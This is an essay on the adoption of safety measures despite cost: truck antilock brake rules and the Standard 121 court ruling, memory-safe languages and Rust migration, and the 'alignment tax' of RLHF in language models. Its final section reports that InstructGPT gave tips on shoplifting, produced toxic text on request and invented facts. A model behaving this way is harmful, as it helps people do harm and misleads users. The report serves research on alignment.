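Operators reported faulty valves and wiring. Some warning lights flashed all the time, while others stayed off when the system failed. Radio interference could set off the antilock device and make the brakes fail without warning. When the device stopped working, the powerful front brakes could lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

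Three spot checks suggested that failures were very common. General Motors reported in a letter of April 1974, before the rule took effect, that 59% of the antilock systems it had checked were not working. The haulage company Consolidated Freightways testified in October 1975 that 65% of the devices on its trailers had malfunctioned, and in March 1976 it found malfunctions on 48% of trailers. The samples were quite small, as Ely acknowledged, and all three figures came from companies that had to build or buy the equipment. Even so, the true rate would have to be far lower for the devices to count as reliable.

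The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock devices as soon as its new buses arrived, because it expected the devices to endanger passengers. This is better evidence of a performance problem than a complaint about price would be, because Greyhound had already paid for the devices, at an industry estimate of $1,200 to $1,500 per vehicle, and could not get the money back by disconnecting them. However, it acted on an expectation rather than a test of its own. After a hearing in October 1975, the agency suspended the standard for buses for a year, citing the erratic behaviour of their antilock equipment.

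### What the court found missing

Paccar, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, joined with the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade group for trucking companies, and an association of truck-body builders to sue the agency. They argued that nobody had shown a need for the new brakes, that the brakes cost too much and that the technology was not ready.

The court rejected the argument that the standard was unnecessary. Trucks took much longer to stop than the cars around them, and two studies had found that preventing wheel lockup and jackknifing would make roads substantially safer. Ely wrote that no one disputed that antilock brakes would help once engineers had perfected them. The court still held that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when it took effect, because the agency had not checked how the new trucks performed in ordinary use.

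Before March 1975, the agency's only reliability tests on trucks with the new components were part of a University of Michigan study, and they did not include stops at the higher speeds. In July 1976 its lawyers admitted that it had run no compliance tests since the rule took effect. It relied instead on assurances from some manufacturers, the lack of reported crashes caused by antilock devices, and tests of just three tractor-trailers in summer 1975.

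The court struck down the 60-mph stopping distances, which removed the practical need for antilock brakes. It also objected to the test method, in which the agency defined a dry road by a "skid number". This measure of friction changes as a surface wears, and it assumed a type of tyre no longer in production. Manufacturers could not be sure that a truck which passed on their own track would pass on the agency's, so they had another reason to fit stronger brakes than the limit required.

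The agency did not accept that antilock brakes could make roads more dangerous. Yet an agency official explained in a letter to a trailer manufacturer that the requirement had been invalid from the start (Levin 1978, *FMVSS Interpretation*). Dealers and repair shops could therefore legally disconnect the devices, though not as a substitute for repairing a safety defect.

### The fleet study

Between 1988 and 1993 the agency collected the kind of evidence the court had found missing. It followed 200 tractors with antilock brakes and 88 without in their normal work for haulage companies, and later added 50 trailers with the brakes and 35 without. Five suppliers each provided systems for 40 of the tractors. Researchers collected maintenance records, interviewed drivers and mechanics, and fitted recorders that monitored the brakes.

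Over two years the 200 tractors covered almost 40 million miles, and about 63% needed some attention to their antilock systems because of normal wear. That figure includes every tractor that needed even one inspection or adjustment in two years, so it is not comparable to the similarly high figure from the 1970s spot checks, which counted only devices that were out of order at the time of the check. Of the 421 incidents in the fleet study, 76% involved no repair or replacement.

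Maintaining the antilock brakes on all 200 tractors cost $18,173, or about $45 per tractor per year. That was 0.046 cents per mile, compared with about $1.38 to $1.54 per mile to run a truck with a driver. False or unexplained warnings accounted for 45% of the maintenance cost. These figures exclude early installation faults, which took an average of 1.35 hours of labour and $106 in parts per tractor to correct, usually under warranty.

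The consequences of a failure had changed even more than the cost. The truck kept its ordinary brakes in all but one of the 421 incidents. In that one, a manufacturing defect in a valve weakened the brakes on two of the truck's five axles, but the driver still managed to stop. During the same period, the tractors needed 580 repairs to brake parts unrelated to the antilock system.

Antilock components on the American tractors failed at roughly two to four times the European rate, which made one part of NHTSA's case weaker than it looked. NHTSA reported 19 component failures, within the range of 4 to 20 that it had predicted from European experience. But the European rate was 1 to 2 failures per 1,000 vehicles per month, or about 5 to 10 failures for 200 tractors over 24 months. Even so, 19 failures in 40 million miles was a good result.

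A follow-up survey found that the results depended heavily on maintenance. In 13 fleets that kept maintaining the systems, 97% of the original test tractors still had working antilock brakes. In three fleets that stopped, two-thirds of the systems no longer worked. That failure rate matched the worst of the 1970s spot checks, even though the equipment was much better, so some of the 1970s failures may have come from neglect as well as poor design. Still, the need for maintenance that mechanics don't yet know how to do is a real disadvantage for an operator deciding whether to buy antilock brakes.

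### The requirement returns

In 1991 Congress ordered the agency to begin work on rules to improve truck brakes. The agency's March 1995 rule required antilock brakes on new tractors from March 1997, on air-braked trailers, buses and other trucks from March 1998, and on heavy vehicles with hydraulic brakes from March 1999.

The later rule differed from Standard 121 in several ways. Manufacturers no longer needed unusually powerful front brakes to comply, and shielded wiring and better electronics had removed the problem of radio interference. The agency replaced the skid number with the road surface's peak friction, which is more relevant to a truck whose wheels keep turning. It also explicitly required antilock brakes, whereas the earlier standard had set limits that left manufacturers little choice but to use them.

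By this time antilock brakes shortened stopping distances instead of lengthening them. In the agency's straight-line tests from 60 mph on dry concrete, every stop with antilock brakes was stable. The brakes shortened the stopping distance by 4% in one test of a fully loaded truck, by 29% in one with an empty trailer and by 47% in one of a tractor with no trailer.

Financial costs remained. In its 1993 proposal, the agency estimated that the equipment would add about $2,900 to the price of an average tractor. It then took apart systems from three manufacturers, worked out what each part cost to make, and lowered its estimate to $857 for a system that met only the rule's minimum requirements. That was less than the $1,200 to $1,500 quoted in the 1970s, even before adjusting for inflation. Fuel, maintenance and lost cargo space would add $201 to $787 over a vehicle's lifetime.

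Trucking companies still doubted that the systems were ready. UPS reported that 40% of a sample of its new vehicles arrived from the factory with the antilock warning light on. The ATA cited a member whose vehicles needed repairs 6 to 13 times as often as those in the fleet study. The agency replied that UPS had not given the causes and that the ATA's member probably counted minor adjustments as repairs, though the agency had not seen that member's records. The agency's own test trucks had also arrived with faults, including 23 tractors that needed rewiring and 12 on which the antilock valves got in the way of the driveshaft.

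The ATA asked for a deadline of December 1999 for tractors, or for a phase-in from a quarter of new vehicles in 1996 to all of them by 1999. It argued that operators needed time to try different systems. The agency refused, partly because six of the seven major American truck manufacturers had already announced antilock brakes as standard on at least some models for 1995. The announcements were some evidence of readiness, though the manufacturers also knew a requirement was likely.

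No truck or brake manufacturer opposed the requirement in principle, though several had objected in the 1970s. In December 1995 the agency answered requests for changes in a second document with the same title, *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). The companies and associations that made these requests, including the ATA and UPS, now generally accepted antilock brakes and disputed only the details.

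### How much safety the delay gave up

The harm done by waiting for better antilock brakes depends on how many crashes the existing ones would have prevented. For the agency's 1995 rule, its engineers reviewed reports of 177 German crashes and judged that the brakes would have prevented 8.86% of crashes involving trucks with trailers. They had no group of trucks with antilock brakes for comparison.

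*The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers* (Allen, 2010), an agency study of real crashes, found a smaller benefit. It compared crashes that antilock brakes might have prevented with crashes they should not have affected, such as a truck being hit from behind. Across seven states, antilock brakes on the tractor reduced all police-reported crashes by about 3%. The estimated reduction in fatal crashes was 2%, which was not statistically significant. The agency had also found almost no net effect on fatal crashes in cars. The true benefit for trucks may be somewhat larger, because some older tractors already had antilock brakes and some newer ones had systems that no longer worked.

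Jackknifing did fall sharply. In Florida, tractors with antilock brakes had 65% to 76% fewer jackknife crashes, depending on whether the trailer had them too. But some other types of crash became more common, including collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, and fatal crashes in which the truck hit the vehicle ahead.

These results prompted William Trescott to ask NHTSA to drop the requirement, let drivers switch the system off, or have it switch off automatically above 55 mph. Trescott accepted that antilock brakes prevented jackknifing, but argued that companies used to fire bad drivers when they jackknifed a truck, and that these drivers now stayed on the road and had other kinds of crashes. NHTSA rejected the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 121; Air Brake Systems* (2011), concluding that removing antilock brakes would lead to more crashes. It could not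 explain the increase in fatal rear-end crashes, which it estimated at 10%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *NHTSA Rejects Petition to Amend Antilock Brake Rule* (2011) reported that no haulage companies or industry groups supported Trescott. The ATA had gone to court over the 1970s standard, so its lack of support for the petition suggests that operators no longer saw the brakes as a serious burden. By then, electronic stability control for trucks relied on antilock technology, so removing that technology would have meant losing stability control too.

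### Whether the antilock devices were to blame

The main reply to the case for waiting is that Standard 121 led manufacturers to fit antilock devices and much more powerful brakes at the same time. The trouble on the road therefore doesn't show that antilock devices alone would have made trucks more dangerous.

Trucks built in 1975 had powerful front brakes that depended on the antilock device to keep them from locking. If the device failed, the driver was left with those brakes and no protection against locking, whereas a failure on a truck with ordinary brakes usually leaves the driver with ordinary brakes. A new tractor could also be a poor match for an older trailer, because the tractor's brakes came on harder and at a different time. According to NHTSA, drivers found this so disturbing that they reported it as brake failure. The agency had an interest in defending antilock technology,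 but the court also blamed the combination of the devices with "overpowered" front axles.

The spot checks fit this explanation. They counted devices that did not work, not accidents or trucks that failed to stop. A broken antilock unit on a truck with mild brakes wastes money but is not necessarily dangerous.

Radio interference made the antilock device release and reapply the brakes continuously, which let out the compressed air and left the truck with much less braking power. This could happen however powerful the front brakes were, so a rule that required antilock devices without changing the brakes themselves would have avoided many of the problems, but not this one. Operators in 1975 therefore had good reason to distrust the devices themselves, though less than the record of the whole package suggests.

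The agency had started to separate the two changes before the court ruled. Its 1976 stopping-distance limit of 293 feet no longer required such aggressive front brakes. But most of the failures described in the opinion came from trucks built to meet the shorter distances, and the ruling removed the requirement before there was much evidence of how antilock devices performed with milder brakes.

The shorter stopping distances also became achievable in time, which suggests that NHTSA's 1971 target was reasonable but almost four decades too early. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013) notes that a 2009 rule cut the limit for most loaded tractors from 355 to 250 feet. That is close to the 245 feet the agency adopted in 1971, though the test surfaces were not identical.

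### Whether the early mandate lengthened the delay

The failed mandate badly damaged the American market for truck antilock brakes. One manufacturer, AC Spark Plug, made about 180,000 units a year before the 1978 ruling but only about 500 by 1984. American manufacturers stopped both selling and developing the devices, and so lost years in which they might have improved them.

The fall in production makes the harm look greater than it was, because the rule had created most of the demand. Without the rule, manufacturers would probably have sold few units in the 1970s and might have developed the technology slowly anyway. Western Europe had no comparable failed mandate, yet by 1987 only about 4.5% of its trucks and tractors had antilock brakes. European countries began requiring them on new models of the heaviest trucks in October 1991, about five years before the American deadline for tractors.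 If Europe is a fair guide to what would have happened in the United States, the early mandate lengthened the delay by a few years at most. American operators could also benefit from progress abroad, and the German company Bosch supplied some of the systems in the fleet study.

The agency's slow pace may explain as much of the delay as the failed mandate does. The court asked in 1978 for evidence from trucks in everyday use, but the fleet study did not begin until 1988. Waiting was reasonable while the devices were unreliable, but it is harder to justify for the later 1980s, when European fleets already had working systems and American operators still had no large trial of their own.

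## The view that something else held adoption back: memory-safe languages

Faulty devices were only one reason American trucks went so long without antilock brakes. In software, other obstacles may have slowed the adoption of safety techniques more than performance did.

Programmers can avoid most memory errors by choosing a memory-safe language such as Java, Python, Go, Swift or Rust, whose ordinary rules stop a program from accessing memory it may not use. Companies nevertheless kept writing operating systems and browsers in C and C++. Rebert and Kern (2024), in *Secure by Design*, put memory errors at about 70% of the serious vulnerabilities in both Chrome and Android.

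The slow spread of Rust is good evidence that speed was not the only obstacle to adopting memory-safe languages. Rust provides memory safety with very little loss of speed, so it should have spread quickly if engineers had avoided such languages only because they were slow. But in October 2026, eleven years after its first stable version, Rust made up 0.39% of the code in the Linux kernel, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

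### Who pays and who benefits

John Regehr, who had wondered in 2012 why so few people used memory-safety tools for C, returned to the question about a year later. Regehr, in *Memory Safe C/C++*, gave four possible explanations:

- The slowdown costs more than the vulnerabilities do.
- The slowdown costs less, but people act as if it cost more, because they pay for it now and for the vulnerabilities later.
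- The tools have other faults, such as crashes and false alarms.
- People got by without memory safety 40 years ago and see no reason to change.

Refusing the tools on performance grounds is sound only if the first explanation is correct. Regehr wanted someone to test this by turning on the best available tool throughout a popular operating system such as Ubuntu. He thought ordinary desktop users would hardly notice the extra load.

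A reader of Regehr's earlier post, gwern, had already suggested why nobody would do this. Gwern guessed that if the maintainers of the GCC compiler made memory safety the default, fewer than 20% of projects would turn it off or change compilers. But gwern thought the maintainers would face public anger and gain very little from a safer internet.

For existing C code, though, speed was still a real obstacle, because full pointer protection made programs several times slower.

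Vivek Haldar answered Regehr with further reasons. Web companies were moving work from personal computers to their own servers, where memory errors did less harm. Security staff also had to divide their attention among other attacks, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Testing tools such as AddressSanitizer caught most memory errors before release. Haldar thought all this had made the problem "manageable".

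Haldar's answer is partly about performance. Haldar wrote that an extra 5% of processor time might not bother a laptop owner but was a serious expense across a data centre, and that phone makers had to save battery power. Later figures support the distinction between servers and other software. Rebert and Kern attribute only 16–29% of vulnerabilities on Google's servers to memory errors, though that figure covers programs written in safe languages such as Go and Java as well. Testing was less reliable than Haldar hoped. In 2023 a severe flaw was found in the WebP image library, although automated tests had run 97.55% of the code in the relevant file.

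Twenty-one researchers and engineers made the most developed version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. In *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) argue that the market fails to reward memory safety. A software maker that adopts it bears the burden immediately, mainly because its engineers have less time for features that customers have asked for. Hospitals, businesses and governments bear most of the harm from a successful attack, and the maker is rarely liable. Buyers can't easily tell a memory-safe product from an unsafe one, so they don't pay more for it. Watson and colleagues add that a maker can truthfully say its work already meets the industry's usual standard.

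A simple inequality captures the argument. Let H be the harm that memory safety would prevent and s the share of that harm that falls on the maker. Let P be the performance cost in money and M the cost of migration, which includes rewriting code and retraining staff. A maker that cares only about profit will adopt a safe language if

s × H > P + M

Society as a whole gains from adoption whenever H is greater than P + M. Suppose that H is $10 million, s is 10%, P is $0.2 million and M is $3 million. Adoption would leave society $6.8 million better off, but the maker would spend $3.2 million to save itself $1 million. Even if the language had no performance cost, the maker would still refuse, because it would spend $3 million to save the same $1 million.

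The same inequality shows why the market-failure argument does not fully explain the delay. When makers bear little of the harm, any cost is more likely to deter them, including lost speed. In the example, a maker with no code to migrate would still reject a performance cost above $1 million. The market failure explains why makers spend too little on safety, but not whether P or M deterred them. Watson and colleagues measured neither, and they write of deployment and development costs that may be "perceived or real". Some of them develop memory-safety technology and would benefit from greater demand for it.

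### How Rust moves the cost to the programmer

Bounds checks do not stop a program from using memory after freeing it. Preventing this error is called temporal safety, and Java and Go provide it with a garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that the running program can no longer reach. The collector uses processor time and can interrupt the program when a delay matters.

Rust does most of this work before the program runs. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through references. The compiler ensures that no reference outlives the value and that no part of the program changes the value while another part still holds an ordinary reference to it.

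Four lines of Rust show the rule at work:

```
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line creates `first`, a reference to the first score. The third line adds a fourth score, and the list may need more room to hold it. If so, the program would copy the whole list to a new place and free the old memory, which `first` would still point to. The Rust compiler refuses to build this program because the third line changes the list while `first` is still in use. A C++ compiler normally accepts the equivalent code, and the finished program may read freed memory.

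The programmer can solve the problem by printing the score before adding the new one, or by copying the number. Either way, the finished program needs no test for this error, so the protection doesn't slow it down. But the programmer has to spend time learning the rules and then arranging the code so that the compiler can confirm it is safe.

Rust programs still check array bounds at run time, and they usually have to count references in structures whose parts refer to each other in a circle. Programmers can also mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which allows a few operations that the compiler can't verify, such as direct access to hardware. Rebert and Kern conclude that temporal safety always requires extra work, either by programmers or by the running program. In Leike's terms, Rust exchanges a performance tax for a development tax.

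### The cost of migration

That development tax is largest for a company with a lot of old code. Google has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, and Rebert and Kern expect that a large-scale rewrite "will likely remain impractical". They think a full transition might take decades. In the meantime, Rust and C++ have to work together, which requires special tools, and C++ code can break the rules that the Rust code next to it depends on.

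Gaynor, a former Firefox security engineer, lists the other difficulties of changing languages in *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering*. A company has to hire people with different skills, retrain its existing staff and adapt its systems for building, testing and crash reporting. It also needs senior engineers who know the new language well enough to review other people's work.

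Gaynor advised companies to avoid most of the rewriting by using a safe language first for new projects, then for new components of existing products, and only then for replacing old components, preferably small ones they already wanted to rewrite. Mozilla replaced an old component, the part of Firefox that works out the appearance of web pages. Its several attempts to spread the C++ version across multiple processor cores had failed because memory errors are harder to avoid when several tasks run at once. A rewrite in Rust succeeded, so in this case memory safety made a faster program possible.

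People can therefore overestimate how much work migration requires, just as they can overestimate how much safety slows a program. An engineer who assumes that every line must be rewritten will expect an unmanageable amount of work. Writing only new code in a memory-safe language takes far less, but a company has to know whether this prevents enough vulnerabilities to be worthwhile.

### What happened in Android

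Google's Android team has tried this approach on a large scale, introducing Rust as an alternative to C and C++ for new code and leaving most of the old code in place. Vander Stoep (November 2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory errors had fallen below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, down from about 76% in 2019, according to Botmonster Tech. A drop this large in a product that still contains so much C and C++ suggests that new code was the main source of memory errors, although the share can also fall if other kinds of vulnerability become more common.

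Vander Stoep also compared the work of writing Rust and C++, using changes of similar size that Android's own developers submitted for review between 2023 and 2025. Many of the developers worked in both languages. By 2025 the team was adding slightly more Rust than C++, so there was plenty of both to compare.

| Measure | Rust compared with C++ |
|---|---|
| Revisions before approval | About 20% fewer |
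| Time in code review | About 25% less |
| Rollback rate, medium and large changes | About four times lower |

A rollback is the removal of a change after it has caused problems. It can hold up several teams, so Vander Stoep considers the lower rollback rate the most valuable of the three improvements. The advantage in review time grew sharply between 2023 and 2024, probably because the team had become more skilled in Rust. If so, the shortage of skills was a real obstacle that shrank with practice.

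These results are observational, because nobody assigned changes to Rust or C++ at random. Teams may have picked Rust for new, self-contained components, while more of the C++ changes were to old, tangled code, which would need more revisions and cause more rollbacks in any language. Comparing changes of the same size doesn't remove this difference.

The measures also leave out the main difficulty of Rust, the time spent learning the language and satisfying its compiler, because review begins only once a developer has a version to submit. A change could take twice as long to write and still pass through review faster. The Android data make it hard to believe that Rust is a lasting burden on a well-supported team, but they don't show how much effort the team needed to become productive, and a smaller company would have less help.

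Vander Stoep reports that the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities was more than 1,000 times lower in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust and one known flaw of this kind, in a library for reading images. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in the team's historical data for C and C++, which works out to a 5,000-fold reduction. The team fixed the flaw before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned an attack into a crash.

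A single event gives only a rough rate. If such flaws occur independently, a standard 95% range for the reduction is about 900-fold to 200,000-fold, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The greater problem is that attackers and researchers have searched Android's C and C++ for many years, whereas most of its Rust is recent, and closer inspection may find more flaws in it. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reported that an AI scanning system at Microsoft had found several memory errors in Rust's standard library, including some that code with no `unsafe` blocks could trigger. Even if the true rate of flaws in Android's Rust were fifty times higher, Rust would still be far safer than C++.

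### Government pressure

Governments have tried to change the incentives that Watson and colleagues describe. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued advice on memory safety by April 2023. That December, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries published *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps*, addressed to executives as well as engineers. The White House published its own report in February 2024.

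CISA later asked software makers to publish a plan for memory safety by January 1, 2026, according to the security company Curtail. The request was guidance, not law, but Curtail expects federal buyers to make it a requirement in practice. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led CISA's Secure by Design programme, persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. Both have since left the agency. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that they wanted to extend that work from outside government.

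A company can ignore a pledge or a published plan with little penalty, so neither hardly increases the share of the harm that the company bears. Liability would increase that share, and a purchasing rule would put sales at risk. Watson and colleagues want a standard because they think both measures are difficult without an agreed, technology-neutral definition of memory safety. Even with growing pressure from regulators and insurers, they expect almost all new systems for critical uses to be memory-safe only by 2037, and ordinary new products between 2038 and 2047.

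### Migration in 2026

By October 2026 several large projects had adopted Rust, but most were adding it around their old code. Botmonster Tech gives these figures:

| Project | Code in Rust | Older code |
|---|---|---|
| Android | About 5 million lines | C and C++ remain |
| Linux kernel | 120,019 of 31 million lines | C remains |
| Windows | A few small components | C and C++ remain |
| Git | One small subsystem | C remains |
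| Ubuntu's core utilities | All of them, from version 26.10 | Replaced |

More than half of the Rust in Linux is third-party libraries, and the kernel's developers have written only about 56,000 lines. They disagree about how much Rust helps. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, estimated that it would have prevented 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected that Rust fixes some easy mistakes but not logic errors.

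Ubuntu's experience shows that replacing old, well-tested code can introduce new flaws, a drawback of migration unrelated to speed. An audit of the Rust versions of its core utilities, the basic commands for tasks such as copying and deleting files, found 113 problems. Ubuntu's developer, Canonical, published 44 of them as security vulnerabilities. They were mistakes that developers had made during the rewrite, and none was a memory error. One let the delete command bypass the safeguard protecting the whole file system.

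AI has recently made memory errors in old code much easier to find. SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026) reported that companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by August 2026, not all of them memory errors, and were struggling to fix them quickly. Mozilla put fixes for 271 AI-discovered flaws into a single version of Firefox. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, received 372 reports in one email. The maintainer's account, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), describes testing them and finding no false alarms.

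In principle, AI-discovered vulnerabilities should speed up migration, because software makers now have to deal with harm that used to be hidden. SiliconANGLE's *Safer software construction counters AI-driven threats* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI is forcing security teams to move from patching towards safer construction. But Mozilla and radare2 responded by patching, and fixing hundreds of flaws can occupy engineers who would otherwise rewrite the code. The evidence so far doesn't show that these discoveries have sped up migration.

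AI has had a clearer effect on the effort of rewriting code. In 2026, AI agents translated more than 535,000 lines of Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, into Rust in 11 days. Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for reading images, in Rust without losing speed, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). People still had to supervise the work. Rosario Mastrogiacomo, a strategist interviewed by the security company ReversingLabs, doubts that AI removes the hardest part, knowing how the old code should behave when nobody has written it down. The think tank IFP sees human review as the new bottleneck.

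These rewrites are a rough test of what had been holding companies back. In 2026, rewriting code took much less work than before, without Rust becoming much faster, and some projects then moved, as one would expect if migration had been the main obstacle. The test is weak because there are few cases and not all of them concern memory safety. GitHub, for example, moved more than 800,000 lines to Rust in three months, but that code was in TypeScript, which was already memory-safe.

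### Speed decided which languages engineers considered

Migration costs explain why Rust spread slowly, but not why engineers waited for Rust when other memory-safe languages had been available for decades. One of Regehr's readers pointed out that Modula-2 and Ada had offered safer ways to write operating systems about 30 years earlier. Java has been available since the 1990s.

Many engineers rejected memory-safe languages as too slow before considering how much work a rewrite would take. A researcher who had worked on memory safety for C told Regehr of hearing that anything more than 1% overhead "would be totally unacceptable". Another of Regehr's readers dismissed Microsoft's bounds-checked C++ library as "just not realistic" for work that needed any performance. Someone with a 1% limit would never consider a garbage-collected language, even if migrating to it were easy.

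This judgment was sound for some software. Android contains a lot of Java and Kotlin, but Vander Stoep doesn't consider them substitutes for C++ in the parts of an operating system that need predictable timing and close control of the hardware. Rust was acceptable there because it needed no garbage collector. Android, Linux and Windows now use Rust in places where Java never displaced C or C++. A memory-safe language that slows programs little got further in these systems than slower ones did, which is hard to explain if beliefs about speed made no difference.

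Beliefs that safety reduces performance also helped create the migration problem. Regehr noted that programmers had written much of the surviving C code when computers were slow and had little memory, and that it no longer needed to be in C. Part of the work of migrating in 2026 therefore results from decisions programmers made decades earlier for performance.

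## Was the cost measured on what users valued? Language models trained on human feedback

Programmers who argued about memory safety agreed that running time mattered and knew how to measure it, but developers of language models had no such agreement about performance. In the early 2020s, researchers mostly compared models by their scores on public test sets. Training on human feedback lowered some of those scores, but people who tried the trained models strongly preferred them. Whether the training reduced performance therefore depended on whether performance meant test scores or users' preferences.

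Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, using a score learned from their preferences. Researchers worried early on that it would carry an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance from making the model aligned, but within a few years nearly every chatbot was trained with it.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This base model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's 2020 base model, GPT-3, for a short story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT, the version they had trained on human feedback, wrote the story.

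They made InstructGPT in four steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
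4. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking saves labour, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs.

The reward model r gives each answer a number. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its training minimises

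loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is one point higher, and to 95% if it is three points higher.

The reward model is only an imperfect copy of the contractors' judgment, so a language model that pursues its score too hard can end up with answers that score well and read badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

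score = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. They set β to 0.02. Suppose an answer has 100 words and training has made each of them about 1.65 times as likely as before. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 50, and the penalty is one point. That is enough to cancel a 73% preference, so the model can change a lot, but only for answers that people like clearly better.

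### What the early papers measured

Before anyone had measured whether alignment weakened a general assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, tested a much milder method than RLHF. They put a 4,600-word text in front of each request, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two sets of programming problems, this made small models worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a word-prediction test. The researchers warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance.

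Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on some benchmarks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, which had 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
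| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The heavy losses were on tests where the model had to write an answer, while its scores fell little or rose on tests where it only had to choose between given answers.

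Part of the loss may therefore have been a change of style. DROP and SQuAD compare the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The second largest age group was 25 to 44", the answer is correct but gets roughly half marks because six of its nine words are surplus. The DROP scores fit this explanation. With no worked examples to show the expected format, the final InstructGPT scored 15.23 against GPT-3's 27.53. With examples, the gap was less than two points. A model that had lost the ability to read a passage would hardly recover so well after seeing a few sample answers. A model trained only to imitate the contractors scored 15.79 without examples, so most of that loss occurred without reinforcement learning.

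The last column of the table shows the repair. Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective:

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

E stands for an average. The first average is over prompts and the model's answers. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text, and it rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary writing well. The researchers set γ to 27.8. Increasing β instead, which ties the model more tightly to its starting point, didn't restore the scores in a small model, even with a hundredfold increase. Mixing in the original training text doubled the training time, and the contractors liked the answers about as much as they did without it.

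Like the first tools for checking C pointers, the first version of RLHF reduced measured performance much more than necessary. This time the same researchers measured the loss and reduced it, and they published both results in one paper.

### What customers used the models for

Contractors who compared answers to customers' prompts preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions.

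The benchmarks had not captured this because they tested a small part of what people did with the models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts. Classification and question answering, which fill the public test sets because they are easy to score automatically, made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues tested this explanation by training GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test tasks with instructions. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

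These percentages have several limitations. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the contractors weren't the customers who had written the prompts. Some of the contractors had also supplied the training data, though a separate group who had supplied none of it gave similar results. The prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike says that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

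A more serious problem is that InstructGPT was only partly a safety technique. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was harmful. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model gave tips. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no fewer without such an instruction, and many more when told to be offensive. It invented facts about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from a given text. The preference results therefore show that following instructions makes a model more useful, but they provide little evidence about how much training a model to refuse reduces its performance.

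Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained language models at Anthropic to be both helpful and harmless. They collected one set of comparisons in which workers picked the more helpful answer, and another in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did far worse than chance on the other. This would be expected if the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the most harmful.

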